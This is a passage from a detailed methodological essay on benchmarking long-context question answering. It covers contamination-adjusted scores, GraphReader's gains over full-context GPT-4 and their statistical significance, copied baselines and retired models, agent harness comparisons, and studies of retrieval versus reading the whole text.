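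Both runs use the same questions, so anyone with the individual answers can avoid this problem by counting the questions the model got right without the document but wrong with it. If there are many more of these than lucky guesses would explain, the adjusted score isn't reliable.

Comparing different base models is harder. The table applies the formula to QuALITY scores from Pang and colleagues (the first row) and Yang and colleagues (the rest):

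| Model and text supplied | Closed-book | With text | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTaV3-large, excerpts | 43.3% | 55.4% | 21% |
| GPT-3.5, whole article | 44.8% | 72.6% | 50% |
| GPT-4, whole article | 51.3% | 86.1% | 71% |
| Llama 3 8B, retrieved passages | 39.5% | 60.4% | 34% |
| Llama 3 8B trained on text about the articles, retrieved passages | 56.2% | 62.6% | 15% |

The adjustment seems reasonable for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but the last two rows show that it can be misleading. The extra training raised Llama's score with retrieved passages by about 2 points, yet its adjusted score fell by more than half. Llama had probably learned many of the answers that retrieval would have found anyway, which left the hard questions, rather than become much worse at using the passages.

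An adjusted score therefore covers a different set of questions for each model. To compare two base models, it is fairer to use only the questions that neither could answer closed-book, and to report how many such questions there were.

### What each remedy costs

A filter removes only the questions that the model used for filtering could answer without the document. Filtering with GPT-4o therefore suits a comparison in which GPT-4o is the base model, as it was for Li, Cao and colleagues. A newer model may still be able to answer many of the remaining questions without the document. Comparing GPT-4o with a different model on the filtered test puts GPT-4o at a disadvantage, because the filter removed the questions GPT-4o could answer without the document but kept those that only the other model could.

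Filtering can also change a test's mix of topics. In the film study, Bamman and colleagues lost 39% of their questions about how a film represents gender and social identity, but only 13% of those about setting. People discuss representation much more often online. The overall mix barely changed because few questions were about representation, but a test with more of them would have changed a lot. Removing questions also makes scores less precise. Cutting MuSiQue from 2,200 questions to 1,663 makes the standard error about 15% larger.

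New texts avoid the problem for a while, but later models can learn them once they are public, as GPT-4 Turbo had learned the older news. Good questions about new texts are also expensive. Pang and colleagues spent $9.10 per question in 2021, and at that rate 2,000 questions would cost about $18,000.

Invented texts stay usable as tests for longer. Glockner and colleagues had GPT-4o write 15 series of fictional news events, with 1,800 articles about them. They checked the invented names against Wikipedia. They also had GPT-4o suggest several ways for each series to continue and picked one at random, so that the series wouldn't simply retell a real event under new names.

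Quality control removed 42.5% of the questions because GPT-4o couldn't answer them from the facts it had used to write them. In a check of 350 of the final questions, at least two of three people agreed with the official answer 94% of the time. GPT-4o also wrote all the articles, so a system that scores well on them may not do as well on a novel.

Renaming the people and places in an existing text takes less work, and the MuSiQue evidence mattered more when Tao and colleagues used invented names. Renaming works less well for a famous story. A model could probably identify the plot of *Ghostbusters II* with every name changed, and it could then still answer how the baby is related to his mother without the document.

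For most comparisons on these three tests, it is enough to keep all the questions and publish whether the base model answered each one closed-book. Readers can then filter the questions themselves and repeat the closed-book run when a newer model comes out.

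## Separating the procedure from the base model

When a new procedure beats older ones, some of the gain may come from a better base model. The usual safeguard is to run every procedure on the same model. Li and colleagues did this with GraphReader, the agent that searches a graph of facts, using one version of GPT-4 for the agent, the 11 set-ups they compared it with, and the judge.

### How GraphReader finds an answer

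Before a question arrives, GraphReader's base model extracts facts and important terms (nouns, verbs and adjectives) from each chunk. A program then merges near-duplicate terms and builds a graph with a node for each remaining term, holding every fact that mentions it. A MuSiQue text in the *LongBench* version produces about 1,030 nodes and 420 facts on average.

The base model then plans its search and starts from five nodes. At each node it reads the facts, grouped by the chunk they came from, and either opens some of those chunks or moves on. After reading a chunk and updating its notes, it can read the next chunk it has selected, read the one before or after the current chunk, or stop. Each search can take at most ten actions. Finally, the base model compares the notes from all five searches, settles contradictions by majority vote and writes the answer.

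For the question about the currency used where Billy Giles died, a search could start at "Billy Giles", find that he died in Belfast, and then move from "Belfast" to "Northern Ireland" and its currency.

The model searched differently on the two tests. On MuSiQue, it left a node without opening a chunk 59% of the time. On NarrativeQA, it opened a chunk 65% of the time, and its most common next step was to read an adjacent chunk.

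Li and colleagues also tested the procedure with parts removed. Picking nodes at random sharply lowered the strict judge's score, from 59.0 to 35.0 on MuSiQue and from 65.0 to 53.0 on NarrativeQA. Removing the plan lowered the scores only to 56.0 and 63.0, and drops this small could be due to chance.

### What a fixed model controls for

Every set-up used gpt-4-1106-preview, which the GraphReader paper calls GPT-4-128k, so they all had the same prior knowledge and reading ability. Any bias in the judge towards its own model's answers should also have affected all the set-ups about equally. That leaves the procedure, its prompts and chance to explain any difference in scores.

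A fixed model doesn't show whether another model would gain as much. For a base model m, the gain is

gain(m) = score of the procedure with m − score of full-context reading with m

On MuSiQue, GraphReader raised GPT-4's score from 52.0 to 59.0, a gain of 7 points. A model that reads long texts better would score higher without GraphReader and might gain less from it. Li and colleagues attribute much of GraphReader's advantage on long texts to GPT-4 overlooking details in the middle of them. If they are right, a model without this weakness has less to gain.

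The score with only the gold evidence, 66.0, roughly indicates how much better selection of text could raise the score. On 200 questions, GPT-4 got 104 right with the full text, 118 with GraphReader and 132 with the gold evidence, so GraphReader closed half of the gap between the full text and the gold evidence. GPT-4 missed the other 68 questions even when given the right paragraphs, so most of them probably needed a better reader or a better reference answer. Current models are much better readers, averaging 87% on the original version of MuSiQue in the tests by Tao and colleagues.

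### Fourteen questions out of 200

GraphReader's lead of 7 points on MuSiQue is 14 questions, and its lead of 1.5 points on NarrativeQA is 3 questions. On MuSiQue, each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the difference has one of 5.0 if the two scores are treated as independent. The 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or 9.7 points. The same calculation for all four tests that Li and colleagues took from *LongBench* gives:

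| Test | Questions | GraphReader | Full text | Lead in points | 95% margin in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 300 | 84.3 | 83.3 | 1.0 | 5.9 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 300 | 83.7 | 77.3 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| MuSiQue | 200 | 59.0 | 52.0 | 7.0 | 9.7 |
| NarrativeQA | 200 | 65.0 | 63.5 | 1.5 | 9.4 |
| All four | 1,000 | 75.2 | 71.3 | 3.9 | 3.7 |

Together, the tests suggest that GraphReader beats full-context reading with this GPT-4 by a few points on average, though no single test gives clear evidence of this. Of the 39 extra correct answers, 33 come from 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue. GraphReader's lead over BM25 retrieval with three chunks is much clearer, at 15.5 points on MuSiQue and 20.5 on NarrativeQA.

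These margins are wider than they need to be, because both systems answered the same questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends comparing such systems question by question. Questions that both get right or both get wrong don't show which is better, so McNemar's exact test, a paired test, uses only the questions where they differ. Let b be the number that only GraphReader got right and c the number that only full-context reading got right. If the two systems were equally good, each of these questions would be equally likely to count toward b or c. The test gives the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the one observed. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), a paper on a Yiddish language model, uses the test to compare two models word by word.

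The totals fix b − c at 14 for MuSiQue but leave b + c unknown, and the result depends on it:

| Questions where the systems differ | Only GraphReader right | Only full text right | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 22 | 8 | 0.016 |
| 44 | 29 | 15 | 0.049 |
| 50 | 32 | 18 | 0.065 |
| 100 | 57 | 43 | 0.19 |

By the usual 5% standard, the lead is significant only if the systems differ on at most 44 questions. (A common approximation, which divides the lead, counted in questions, by the square root of the number of questions on which they differ, allows up to 50.) If the two systems' successes were unrelated, they would differ on about 99 questions. In practice, many of the same questions are easy for both. A correlation of 0.5 between their results would reduce that number to about 50, which is borderline.

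GraphReader's lead on NarrativeQA would not be significant under any split of questions gained and lost. Even if it had gained three questions and lost none, the p-value would be 0.25, the chance that three coin tosses all land the same way.

With a correlation of 0.5, a paired test needs about 400 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 7 points. For a gain of 1.5 points, it needs about 8,000, and NarrativeQA's full test set has more than that. Li, Cao and colleagues point out that most studies comparing retrieval with full-context reading use only a few datasets of around 200 questions each. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, cites a 2020 finding that test sets of standard size in language research are too small to reliably detect many of the effects that papers report as significant.

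Questions about the same text tend to be easy or hard together. When Miller measured this with Anthropic models on two reading tests, allowing for shared passages raised the standard error by 10% on one and tripled it on the other. Anyone comparing systems on QuALITY or NarrativeQA should therefore calculate the standard error by text, not by question.

A model can also answer the same question differently on a second run. Averaging several runs reduces this noise but doesn't replace having more questions. In Miller's example, where questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, averaging two runs cuts the variance by a third, and averaging four cuts it by half. No number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds.

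### The 75% gain at 128,000 tokens

The GraphReader paper reports a relative gain of 75% over GPT-4 on texts at the 128,000-token level. The result comes from HotpotWikiQA-mixup, a multi-hop test that mixes the documents needed for each question with varying amounts of other text. To save money, Li and colleagues used only 50 questions per length. At this length, GraphReader scored 28.0 and GPT-4 scored 16.0 under the strict judge, or 14 correct answers against 8. In a paired test, this six-question difference would be significant only if GraphReader also correctly answered every question that GPT-4 got right.

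GPT-4 also didn't receive all of the text, because Li and colleagues cut the end off documents too long for its window, at this level and at the 256,000 level. Texts across the five levels average 142,400 tokens, and those at the longest level average 358,300. If the other four average lengths double from one level to the next, the "128,000" texts have about 190,000 tokens, and GPT-4 received roughly the first two thirds. Some of its wrong answers may therefore be due to missing text.

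Two simpler setups help separate the effect of the graph from the effect of seeing the whole text. In both, GPT-4 read the document in order, one chunk at a time, with the same 4,000-token window as GraphReader. In one, it also carried notes forward.

| Correct answers out of 50, strict judge | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, full text or as much as fits | 19 | 13 | 11 | 8 | 7 |
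| GPT-4, chunk by chunk | 9 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 14 |
| GPT-4, chunk by chunk with notes | 11 | 13 | 14 | 12 | 13 |
| GraphReader | 21 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 15 |

At the two longest lengths, the judge's scores for reading in order were closer to GraphReader's than to GPT-4's. GraphReader's lead over reading in order is much larger by the paper's modified F1. At the longest length, it scored 33.0, against 14.8 for reading in order with notes. How much the graph appears to add therefore depends on which measure is used. GraphReader is ahead at all five lengths, which is stronger evidence than a lead at any one of them, although the five lengths probably reuse the same questions.

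### A small window can still mean many tokens

On the texts averaging 358,300 tokens, GraphReader's 52,800 tokens per question would fill its 4,000-token window 13 times. ReadAgent used 48,700.

Both figures count only the search. To build the graph, the base model must first read every chunk, which adds 358,300 input tokens. Under the prompt's limit, it can also write up to 1,024 tokens of facts and terms for each 2,000-token chunk, or about 183,000 for the whole document. GraphReader therefore processes between 411,000 and 594,000 tokens for a single question, while a model with a large enough window could process 358,300 by reading the text once.

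GraphReader can reuse its graph for further questions about the same document, so by this count it uses fewer tokens than repeated full-context reading from the second question on. The break-even point in money comes later, because output tokens cost more than input tokens and providers charge less for text the model has already processed.

On MuSiQue, each question comes with its own set of articles. GraphReader must read all of them to build a graph for one question, so it processes more text than full-context reading does. It can still be useful if the only available model has a small context window. But a score labelled "4k" next to one labelled "128k" doesn't mean that the first system used less text.

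### Copied baselines and retired models

Later papers have reused Li and colleagues' scores as a baseline. *Joint Enhancement of Relational Reasoning for Long-Context LLMs* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) introduced JERR, which also builds a graph from the text. Chen, Shen and colleagues ran JERR on GPT-4-128k, using samples of the same size and length, and compared its scores with those reported in the GraphReader paper. JERR scored 60.5 on MuSiQue and 68.0 on NarrativeQA by the strict judge, against GraphReader's 59.0 and 65.0.

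Those leads are three questions on MuSiQue and six on NarrativeQA. Chen and colleagues conclude that JERR outperforms GraphReader, but the MuSiQue lead can't be significant, and the NarrativeQA lead would be significant only if JERR missed nothing that GraphReader got right. Copied totals don't allow a paired test. Copying also introduces small errors. ReadAgent's NarrativeQA score was copied as 63.5 instead of 63.0, and a LongRAG score of 69.0 became 69.2, which no whole number of correct answers out of 200 can produce.

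Researchers can no longer repeat the comparison with ordinary access to the model. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, gpt-4-1106-preview shut down on 26 March 2026. The same page lists a second shutdown date of 23 October 2026, but a developer reported in the forum thread *Deprecation notice* that the model was already gone. OpenAI also plans to retire GPT-5 on 11 December 2026 and the remaining versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027. Developers can sometimes arrange dedicated access after a shutdown, but a small research group probably can't count on it.

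A new paper can therefore copy the GPT-4 rows and run its own procedure on a newer model, or rerun every procedure. The first option mixes the effect of the procedure with the effect of the model. The second requires working code for every procedure. Chen and colleagues, for example, left GraphReader out of their main experiments because they found no public code for it.

### The same procedures on other models

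In those main experiments, Chen and colleagues ran several of the same procedures on qwen-plus, a model from Alibaba. The table shows how far each procedure was ahead of full-context reading, or behind it, by the strict judge:

| Procedure | MuSiQue, GPT-4 | MuSiQue, qwen-plus | NarrativeQA, GPT-4 | NarrativeQA, qwen-plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReadAgent | +2.5 | −2.0 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| LongRAG | −3.0 | −1.0 | −3.0 | +0.5 |
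| GraphRAG | −5.5 | −1.5 | −11.5 | +1.0 |

Four of the six differences change sign between the two models, and GraphRAG's large deficit on NarrativeQA disappears. But two different groups ran these experiments, and with 200 questions per cell, even the 12.5-point change for GraphRAG could be due to chance. The table therefore doesn't establish whether the ranking changed.

Du, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SagaScale*, give much stronger evidence, with 1,124 questions about 103 novels. A language model wrote the questions from passages of the novels and encyclopedia articles about them, whereas people wrote NarrativeQA's from plot summaries. The researchers ran 12 models with three procedures: the full novel, the three chunks most similar to the question, and an agent that could search up to eight times. Five of the set-ups used models with a window of a million tokens:

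| Base model | Three chunks | Agent | Full novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 48.8 | 50.1 | 49.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 50.7 | 58.1 | 72.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.5 | 52.9 | 68.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 47.1 | 53.6 | 72.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.1 | 60.6 | 79.6 |

With GPT-4.1 mini, the agent and the full novel are practically tied. With GPT-4.1, the full novel is 14 points ahead, far more than chance would explain. Both models accept the same amount of text, so the difference must lie in how well they use it. If a paper tested only one of these models, its conclusion about whether sending the whole novel helps would be wrong for the other.

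The order of the other two procedures is much more stable. The agent beat the three chunks in 15 of the 16 set-ups that Du and colleagues tested. The exception was DeepSeek-R1, which scored 48.8 with the three chunks and 40.3 with the agent.

### Five models and five procedures

*LongHarness Bench* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) is designed specifically to compare procedures, which it calls harnesses. It tests five recent models with full-context reading and with four agents. OpenCode and mini-swe-agent are coding agents that can search files and run programs. RLM (recursive language model) splits the text and sends the pieces to further model calls. ReAct alternates between reasoning and actions, and in this test it had tools for searching by meaning.

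The four tasks are harder and more artificial than questions about a story. In one, the system must find the five people out of 160 who meet every condition in a query, using evidence scattered over about 120,000 tokens. In another, it must find the 15 memos out of 700 that contradict the rest. The other two are about program code. An answer counts only if it is completely right, and each system can use up to three million tokens per problem.

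These are the averages over the four tasks, in per cent:

| Procedure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GLM-5.3 | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Kimi-K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-context reading | 60.0 | 9.5 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 |
| RLM | 53.5 | 27.0 | 7.5 | 10.5 | 0.5 |
| OpenCode | 40.5 | 38.0 | 38.5 | 11.5 | 1.5 |
| mini-swe-agent | 68.0 | 42.5 | 33.0 | 25.0 | 0.5 |
| ReAct | 43.0 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 21.0 | 0.0 |

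Full-context reading ranks second of five with GPT-5.6 Sol, and last or tied for last with every other model. OpenCode lowers GPT-5.6 Sol's score by 19.5 points but raises GLM-5.3's by 28.5 and Qwen's by 38.5. The scores come in steps of 2%, which suggests 50 problems per task and 200 in all. These changes are too large to be chance, even with so few problems.

The gap between models depends just as much on the procedure. GPT-5.6 Sol is 50.5 points ahead of GLM-5.3 with full-context reading, but 2.5 points ahead with OpenCode.

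An average can also hide differences between tasks. With GPT-5.6 Sol, mini-swe-agent averaged 8 points higher than full-context reading, but only because of the memo task, where it scored 100% against 44%. It collected the memos' facts in a table and wrote a program to check them against each other. On the other three tasks it scored 2 to 16 points lower, so full-context reading could have had the higher average with a different mix of tasks.

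Token counts, like window sizes, are a poor guide to cost. On the memo task, mini-swe-agent read 367,000 tokens per problem and cost $0.58, while full-context reading took in only 65,000 and cost $1.17. With full-context reading, the model wrote three times as much, and written tokens cost five times as much as new input. Reused input is also heavily discounted. On the people task, OpenCode scored about the same as full-context reading (56% against 58%) but cost $1.72 compared with $0.69.

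Pham and colleagues also ran GPT-5.6 Sol on 50 questions from LongBench v2, a multiple-choice test that is closer to ordinary reading comprehension. All five procedures scored between 60% and 68%, a difference of four questions. With a strong model and a test of this kind, the choice of procedure may hardly affect accuracy, or the sample may be too small to show an effect.

### When a ranking carries over to another model

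A ranking of procedures is most likely to hold across base models when one procedure gives any model something useful that the other can't. For example, an agent that searches several times can recover from a bad first search, which Du and colleagues found helps almost every model. Large gaps also persist across models more often than small ones.

Rankings are less stable when a procedure makes up for a weakness that only some models have. With both GraphReader and OpenCode, the base model doesn't have to read a long text in one go. This helps a model that reads long texts badly, but a model that reads them well may lose more from missing context than it gains.

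An agent also needs a base model that can choose good searches and notice when it hasn't found enough, and some models lack these abilities. Du and colleagues found that models that tended to answer confidently and wrongly did worse as agents, probably because they stopped searching too early. With three fixed chunks, the same tendency did no harm and even seemed to help, since a guess is sometimes right. A stronger model can therefore raise an agent's score too. Laitenberger and colleagues found that ReadAgent roughly caught up with simple retrieval on one test of long novels when they used GPT-4o.

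Scores near zero or near 100% can't establish a ranking. Kimi-K2.6 scored at most 1.5% with any procedure, so its column in the table isn't evidence for or against any of them.

*Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K2.7-Code on 36 AI research tasks with three coding harnesses each. The models ranked in the same order under all three, although the best harness for a given model varied with the type of task. All three harnesses were built for coding, so they probably require similar abilities, whereas full-context reading and an agent differ far more.

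None of these studies ran GraphReader on a newer model. Judging by the results on novels, GraphReader's small lead over full-context reading has probably shrunk or reversed with current models for texts that fit in the context window. This inference calls for caution because some recent models in *LongHarness Bench* still gained a lot from agents on harder tasks.

### The case for keeping an older model

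Using an older model can still be the right choice. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (Lumer et al., 2026) tests an agent that writes a program to start many smaller agents, each with its own tools. The benchmark is Oolong-Synthetic, which requires combining information from many entries in texts of up to four million tokens. The paper runs the agent on GPT-5 because the best published result, from a coding agent, also used GPT-5.

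With GPT-5, their agent scored 81.4% and the coding agent scored 71.8%. With the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5, their agent scored 89.8%. If they had published only the Sonnet 4.5 score for their agent, the improvement would have looked like 18 points. Of those, 9.6 came with the model held fixed, and the other 8.4 came from changing the model.

They had no question-by-question results for the coding agent, so they treated its score as exact and gave a 95% interval of 4.2 to 14.8 points for the gain. But with only 199 questions, that score must be uncertain too, and accounting for this widens the interval to roughly 1 to 18 points. The gain is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

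Using a smaller model can also make the comparison cheaper. At 50 problems per task, running all five procedures in *LongHarness Bench* once cost about $2,150 with GPT-5.6 Sol and $490 with Gemini 3.8 Flash. But by the same accounting, the smaller Qwen3.8-27B cost about $4,450, because its agents read millions of tokens without a discount for reused text.

An older model is therefore a good choice for comparing a new procedure with published results and for finding out which of its parts matter. To support a claim about what people should use now, researchers also need to run both full-context reading and the new procedure on a current model. This adds only two runs, and comparing them with the same two runs on the older model shows whether the gain is growing or shrinking. If the older model has downloadable weights, other researchers can still repeat the comparison on it after the commercial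 models are withdrawn.

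## Comparing retrieval with reading the whole text

Researchers have disagreed for years about whether a model answers better from the whole text or from retrieved parts of it. Li, Cao and colleagues reviewed the dispute as it stood at the end of 2024. Xu and colleagues had found that adding retrieval improved large models at every context length they tested. The study behind Self-ROUTE, a method that lets the model choose between retrieved passages and the full text, found that the full text consistently gave better answers but cost more. The OP-RAG study found that retrieval could beat the full text if the passages were kept in their original order.

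Two larger studies followed in 2025. Li, Cao and colleagues found that reading the full text worked better on stories and Wikipedia questions, while retrieval worked better on dialogue. In *LaRA*, Li, Zhang and colleagues found that neither method was better overall.

### How the older studies came to disagree

The 2024 scores are history, since the models behind them are obsolete, but the reasons for the conflict still apply.

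Whether retrieval beats reading the whole text depends partly on the base model. Xu and colleagues used Llama 2 70B, and Laitenberger and colleagues note that a version with a 4,000-token window plus retrieval matched a version extended to 16,000 tokens that read the full document. A model that reads long texts badly can gain a lot from retrieval. The best amount of retrieved text also depends on the model. Xu and colleagues got their best results with five to ten chunks. In LongBench v2, GPT-4o kept improving with up to 128,000 tokens of retrieved text, while two other models got worse beyond 32,000.

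Another reason is missing text. Self-ROUTE and OP-RAG reached opposite conclusions on the same benchmark, ∞Bench, whose English question-answering texts average more than 180,000 tokens. The benchmark's standard procedure removes the middle of any text that is too long for the model, so a "full-text" score can come from a model that wasn't given the passage containing the answer. Li, Zhang and colleagues instead split the long texts into parts, asked a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, each question once per part, and took a vote among the answers. Its accuracy on the multiple-choice questions rose from 67.7% to 87.9%, well above GPT-4o's 76.0% under the standard procedure. Voting may explain some of the gain, but including the missing text probably explains much of it.

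The samples were also small, typically around 200 questions per dataset. According to the Self-ROUTE study, the two methods give identical answers to about 60% of questions, which leaves about 80 per dataset that can show a difference.

### Full text ahead on 13,628 questions

Li, Cao and colleagues responded with a much larger sample of questions, after removing those that GPT-4o could answer from memory. They scored answers by exact match and retrieved passages with RAPTOR, which adds summaries to the text it searches.

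| Test | Questions | Full text correct | Retrieval correct | Only full text correct | Only retrieval correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | 2,725 | 84.0% | 75.2% | 402 | 162 |
| NarrativeQA | 1,880 | 29.7% | 21.5% | 276 | 123 |
| MuSiQue | 1,663 | 49.4% | 39.9% | 344 | 186 |
| MultiDoc2Dial | 158 | 8.9% | 24.1% | 5 | 29 |
| All 12 tests | 13,628 | 56.3% | 49.0% | 2,287 | 1,294 |

Reading the full text beat retrieval on QuALITY, NarrativeQA and MuSiQue, each time by a margin too large to be chance with this many questions. But on nearly 10% of all the questions, retrieval gave the right answer and reading the full text didn't.

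The finding about dialogue is much weaker. It comes from the 158 questions of MultiDoc2Dial and depends on the scoring rule. On 115 of the questions, neither method's answer was an exact match. On these, the full-text answer had the higher F1 score 60 times and the retrieval answer 29 times. When these F1 comparisons are included, the full text gave the better answer on 65 of the 158 questions and retrieval on 58.

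The MuSiQue result may be slightly biased against retrieval. Li, Cao and colleagues lengthened the Wikipedia texts with distractors, as *LongBench* does. They point out that whoever assembles such a text has already done part of a retriever's work, which helps the full-text system.

They also examined the wrong answers. When only retrieval failed, it was usually because it hadn't found the right passage, and the model then declined to answer. When only the full-text approach failed, the model had often found the passage but misread the question. For example, when asked where a character called Valancourt lost his wealth, it answered "In Gambling", but the reference answer is Paris.

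### What lies behind LaRA's split result

Li, Zhang and colleagues built LaRA for this comparison. It has 2,326 questions about novels, academic papers and financial reports, with texts close to either 32,000 or 128,000 tokens. Across the 11 models they tested, reading the full text scored 2.4 points higher on average than retrieval at the shorter length, while retrieval scored 3.7 points higher at the longer one.

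Much of that reversal comes from one model and one type of question. With the full text at 128,000 tokens, Mistral-Nemo 12B scored 15.2%, against 53.3% with retrieval. And a quarter of each model's overall score comes from questions that the text doesn't answer, where the model should decline. Retrieval did far better on these, by 22.4 points at the longer length. Recalculating the averages from the published scores gives this picture, where a plus sign means that the full text is ahead:

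| Results included | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| All models and questions | +2.4 | −3.7 |
| Without Mistral-Nemo | +4.8 | −0.2 |
| Without unanswerable questions | +6.7 | +2.6 |
| Without either | +8.9 | +6.5 |

The last two rows are the relevant ones for QuALITY, NarrativeQA and the usual version of MuSiQue, which are meant to contain only answerable questions. The first two rows matter more to someone building a system that should report when a document has no answer.

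LaRA also retrieved rather little text. It supplied five chunks of 600 tokens, or at most 3,000 tokens, which is about 2% of the longer texts. When Li, Zhang and colleagues varied the number of chunks from 5 to 30, Qwen 2.5 72B improved steadily, while the 7B version peaked somewhere in between. More retrieved text would probably have helped the strong models and narrowed the full text's lead.

Questions that compare two parts of a text were hardest for retrieval, which trailed reading the whole text by about 15 points at both lengths. These questions often describe one part only vaguely, so a similarity search finds only the other.

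Li, Zhang and colleagues consider QuALITY a poor test for this debate because its texts are too short. Twenty chunks of 300 tokens would contain most articles in full. This is a fair objection to relying on a single score, but the short texts make QuALITY useful for measuring how accuracy changes as a system is given more of a text.

### Two elaborate systems against plain retrieval

In a Stanford study, Laitenberger, Manning and Liu compared RAPTOR and ReadAgent with three simpler procedures at several token budgets. Each comparison used the same base model for all five methods.

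RAPTOR cuts the text into small chunks, groups chunks with similar content, which can come from distant parts of the text, and has a language model summarise each group. It then groups and summarises the summaries, repeating this until a few summaries cover the whole document. For each question, it searches all levels together for the best matches, so the base model may receive original text, summaries or both.

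ReadAgent first has the model split the text into pages at natural breaks and summarize each page. For each question, the model reads all the summaries, chooses up to six pages to reread in full, and then answers.

The simplest alternative, plain retrieval, cuts the text into chunks of at most 100 tokens, ranks them by similarity to the question and adds them, best match first, until the budget is full. DOS RAG (for "document's original structure") picks the same chunks but puts them back in their original order. The last procedure is full-context reading, which Laitenberger and colleagues ran only on QuALITY.

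These are the QuALITY results with GPT-4o, in per cent, by the maximum number of tokens retrieved:

| Procedure | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOS RAG | 74.1 | 81.7 | 84.8 | 86.4 | 88.9 | 90.4 |
| Plain retrieval | 73.0 | 79.4 | 82.0 | 82.8 | 85.0 | 85.9 |
| RAPTOR | 71.8 | 77.0 | 79.6 | 80.9 | 83.7 | 84.9 |

Full-context reading scored 91.2% with an average of 5,800 tokens, higher than every other procedure. ReadAgent scored 87.4% with 4,200 tokens, and DOS RAG scored slightly higher with 4,000. The full text's lead over DOS RAG shrinks from 17.1 points at the smallest token budget to 0.8 at the largest, so the size of a lead over retrieval is hard to interpret unless the budget is also reported.

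With the weaker GPT-4o-mini, the full text had no lead at all. It scored 81.0%, against 81.2% for DOS RAG with 8,000 tokens.

The other two tests have much longer texts. ∞Bench's multiple-choice part has 229 questions on 58 documents. For NarrativeQA, Laitenberger and colleagues used 10,391 test questions and the cheaper GPT-4o-mini.

| Test and procedure | 1,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 30,000 | 40,000 |
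|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∞Bench accuracy, DOS RAG | 75.6 | 85.9 | 90.0 | 91.4 | 93.1 | 91.9 |
| ∞Bench accuracy, plain retrieval | 76.2 | 82.6 | 86.0 | 86.9 | 87.8 | 86.6 |
| ∞Bench accuracy, RAPTOR | 73.8 | 79.0 | 82.4 | 84.4 | 85.0 | 85.9 |
| NarrativeQA F1, DOS RAG | 16.3 | 20.1 | 21.2 | 22.1 | 22.1 | 22.0 |
| NarrativeQA F1, plain retrieval | 15.1 | 17.9 | 18.8 | 19.2 | 19.4 | 19.5 |
| NarrativeQA F1, RAPTOR | 10.5 | 14.2 | 15.9 | 17.3 | 17.8 | 17.9 |

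On ∞Bench with GPT-4o, ReadAgent scored 90.3% using 86,000 tokens per question, and DOS RAG scored 93.1% using 30,000. The 2.8-point lead is about six questions, which could be chance. Laitenberger and colleagues report a spread of about half a point over five runs, but all five runs used the same 229 questions, so the spread doesn't rule out chance. DOS RAG's 8.1-point lead over RAPTOR at 30,000 tokens is too large to be chance.

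ReadAgent scored an F1 of 21.0 on NarrativeQA using 34,000 tokens. DOS RAG scored slightly higher with 10,000 tokens and more clearly higher with 20,000 or more. But all five measures in this experiment count overlapping words, which can badly understate the quality of ReadAgent's answers, as it did in the GraphReader experiments. The NarrativeQA figures are therefore better evidence that ReadAgent uses more tokens than that its answers are worse. The QuALITY result doesn't have this problem, because QuALITY is multiple choice.

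### What each comparison isolates

Plain retrieval and DOS RAG give the model the same chunks, but DOS RAG puts them in their original order, so any difference in score comes from the order. On QuALITY, original order raised accuracy by 1.1 points at 500 tokens and 4.5 at 8,000. At 500 tokens the model sees only five short snippets, so there is little order to restore. Nearly every QuALITY article fits within 8,000 tokens, so at that budget plain retrieval gives the model almost the whole article, but out of order. GPT-4o still answered 85.9% of the questions correctly that way, which suggests that few of them depend on following the story from start to finish.

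Laitenberger and colleagues write that original order helped at every budget on every test, but their results have one small exception. At 1,500 tokens on ∞Bench, plain retrieval was ahead by 0.6 points with GPT-4o and by 1.0 with GPT-4o-mini.

RAPTOR differs from plain retrieval only in its use of summaries, which lowered the score at every budget on all three tests. With a fixed budget, each summary takes up space that original text could have filled, and it may leave out the detail needed to answer the question. All the summaries came from GPT-4o-mini, which was chosen to save money, and a stronger model might have written more useful ones.

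Li, Cao and colleagues had found the opposite about RAPTOR. It scored highest of the retrieval methods they tested, at 38.5%, while three chunk-based methods scored between 20% and 22%. The Stanford result is better evidence about the effect of RAPTOR's summaries, because RAPTOR and plain retrieval had the same token budget and embedding model in that study, whereas separate retrieval packages can also differ in chunk size and in the amount of text supplied.

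ReadAgent and DOS RAG differ in their chunks, summaries, number of model calls and tokens used, so the gap between them shows only which complete system did better and can't be attributed to any one of these differences.

Laitenberger and colleagues state two main limits. First, they tested only multiple-choice and short-answer questions about single documents, so the results may not hold for longer answers, specialist subjects or questions across several documents. This excludes MuSiQue, whose paragraphs come from separate Wikipedia articles and have no original order to restore. Second, they counted only the tokens used to answer questions, not the processing needed to prepare the documents.

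The study also can't show whether DOS RAG beats reading the full text on long stories, because it has no full-text run on NarrativeQA or ∞Bench. Most ∞Bench texts are too long for GPT-4o's 128,000-token window, but the average NarrativeQA story, at 57,000 tokens, would have fitted.

### A shorter input can help by itself

When retrieval beats the full text, the model may have overlooked something in the full text that the retriever found. The length of the input may also be a cause. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) reports that models can do worse on a longer input even when they have found everything needed to answer.

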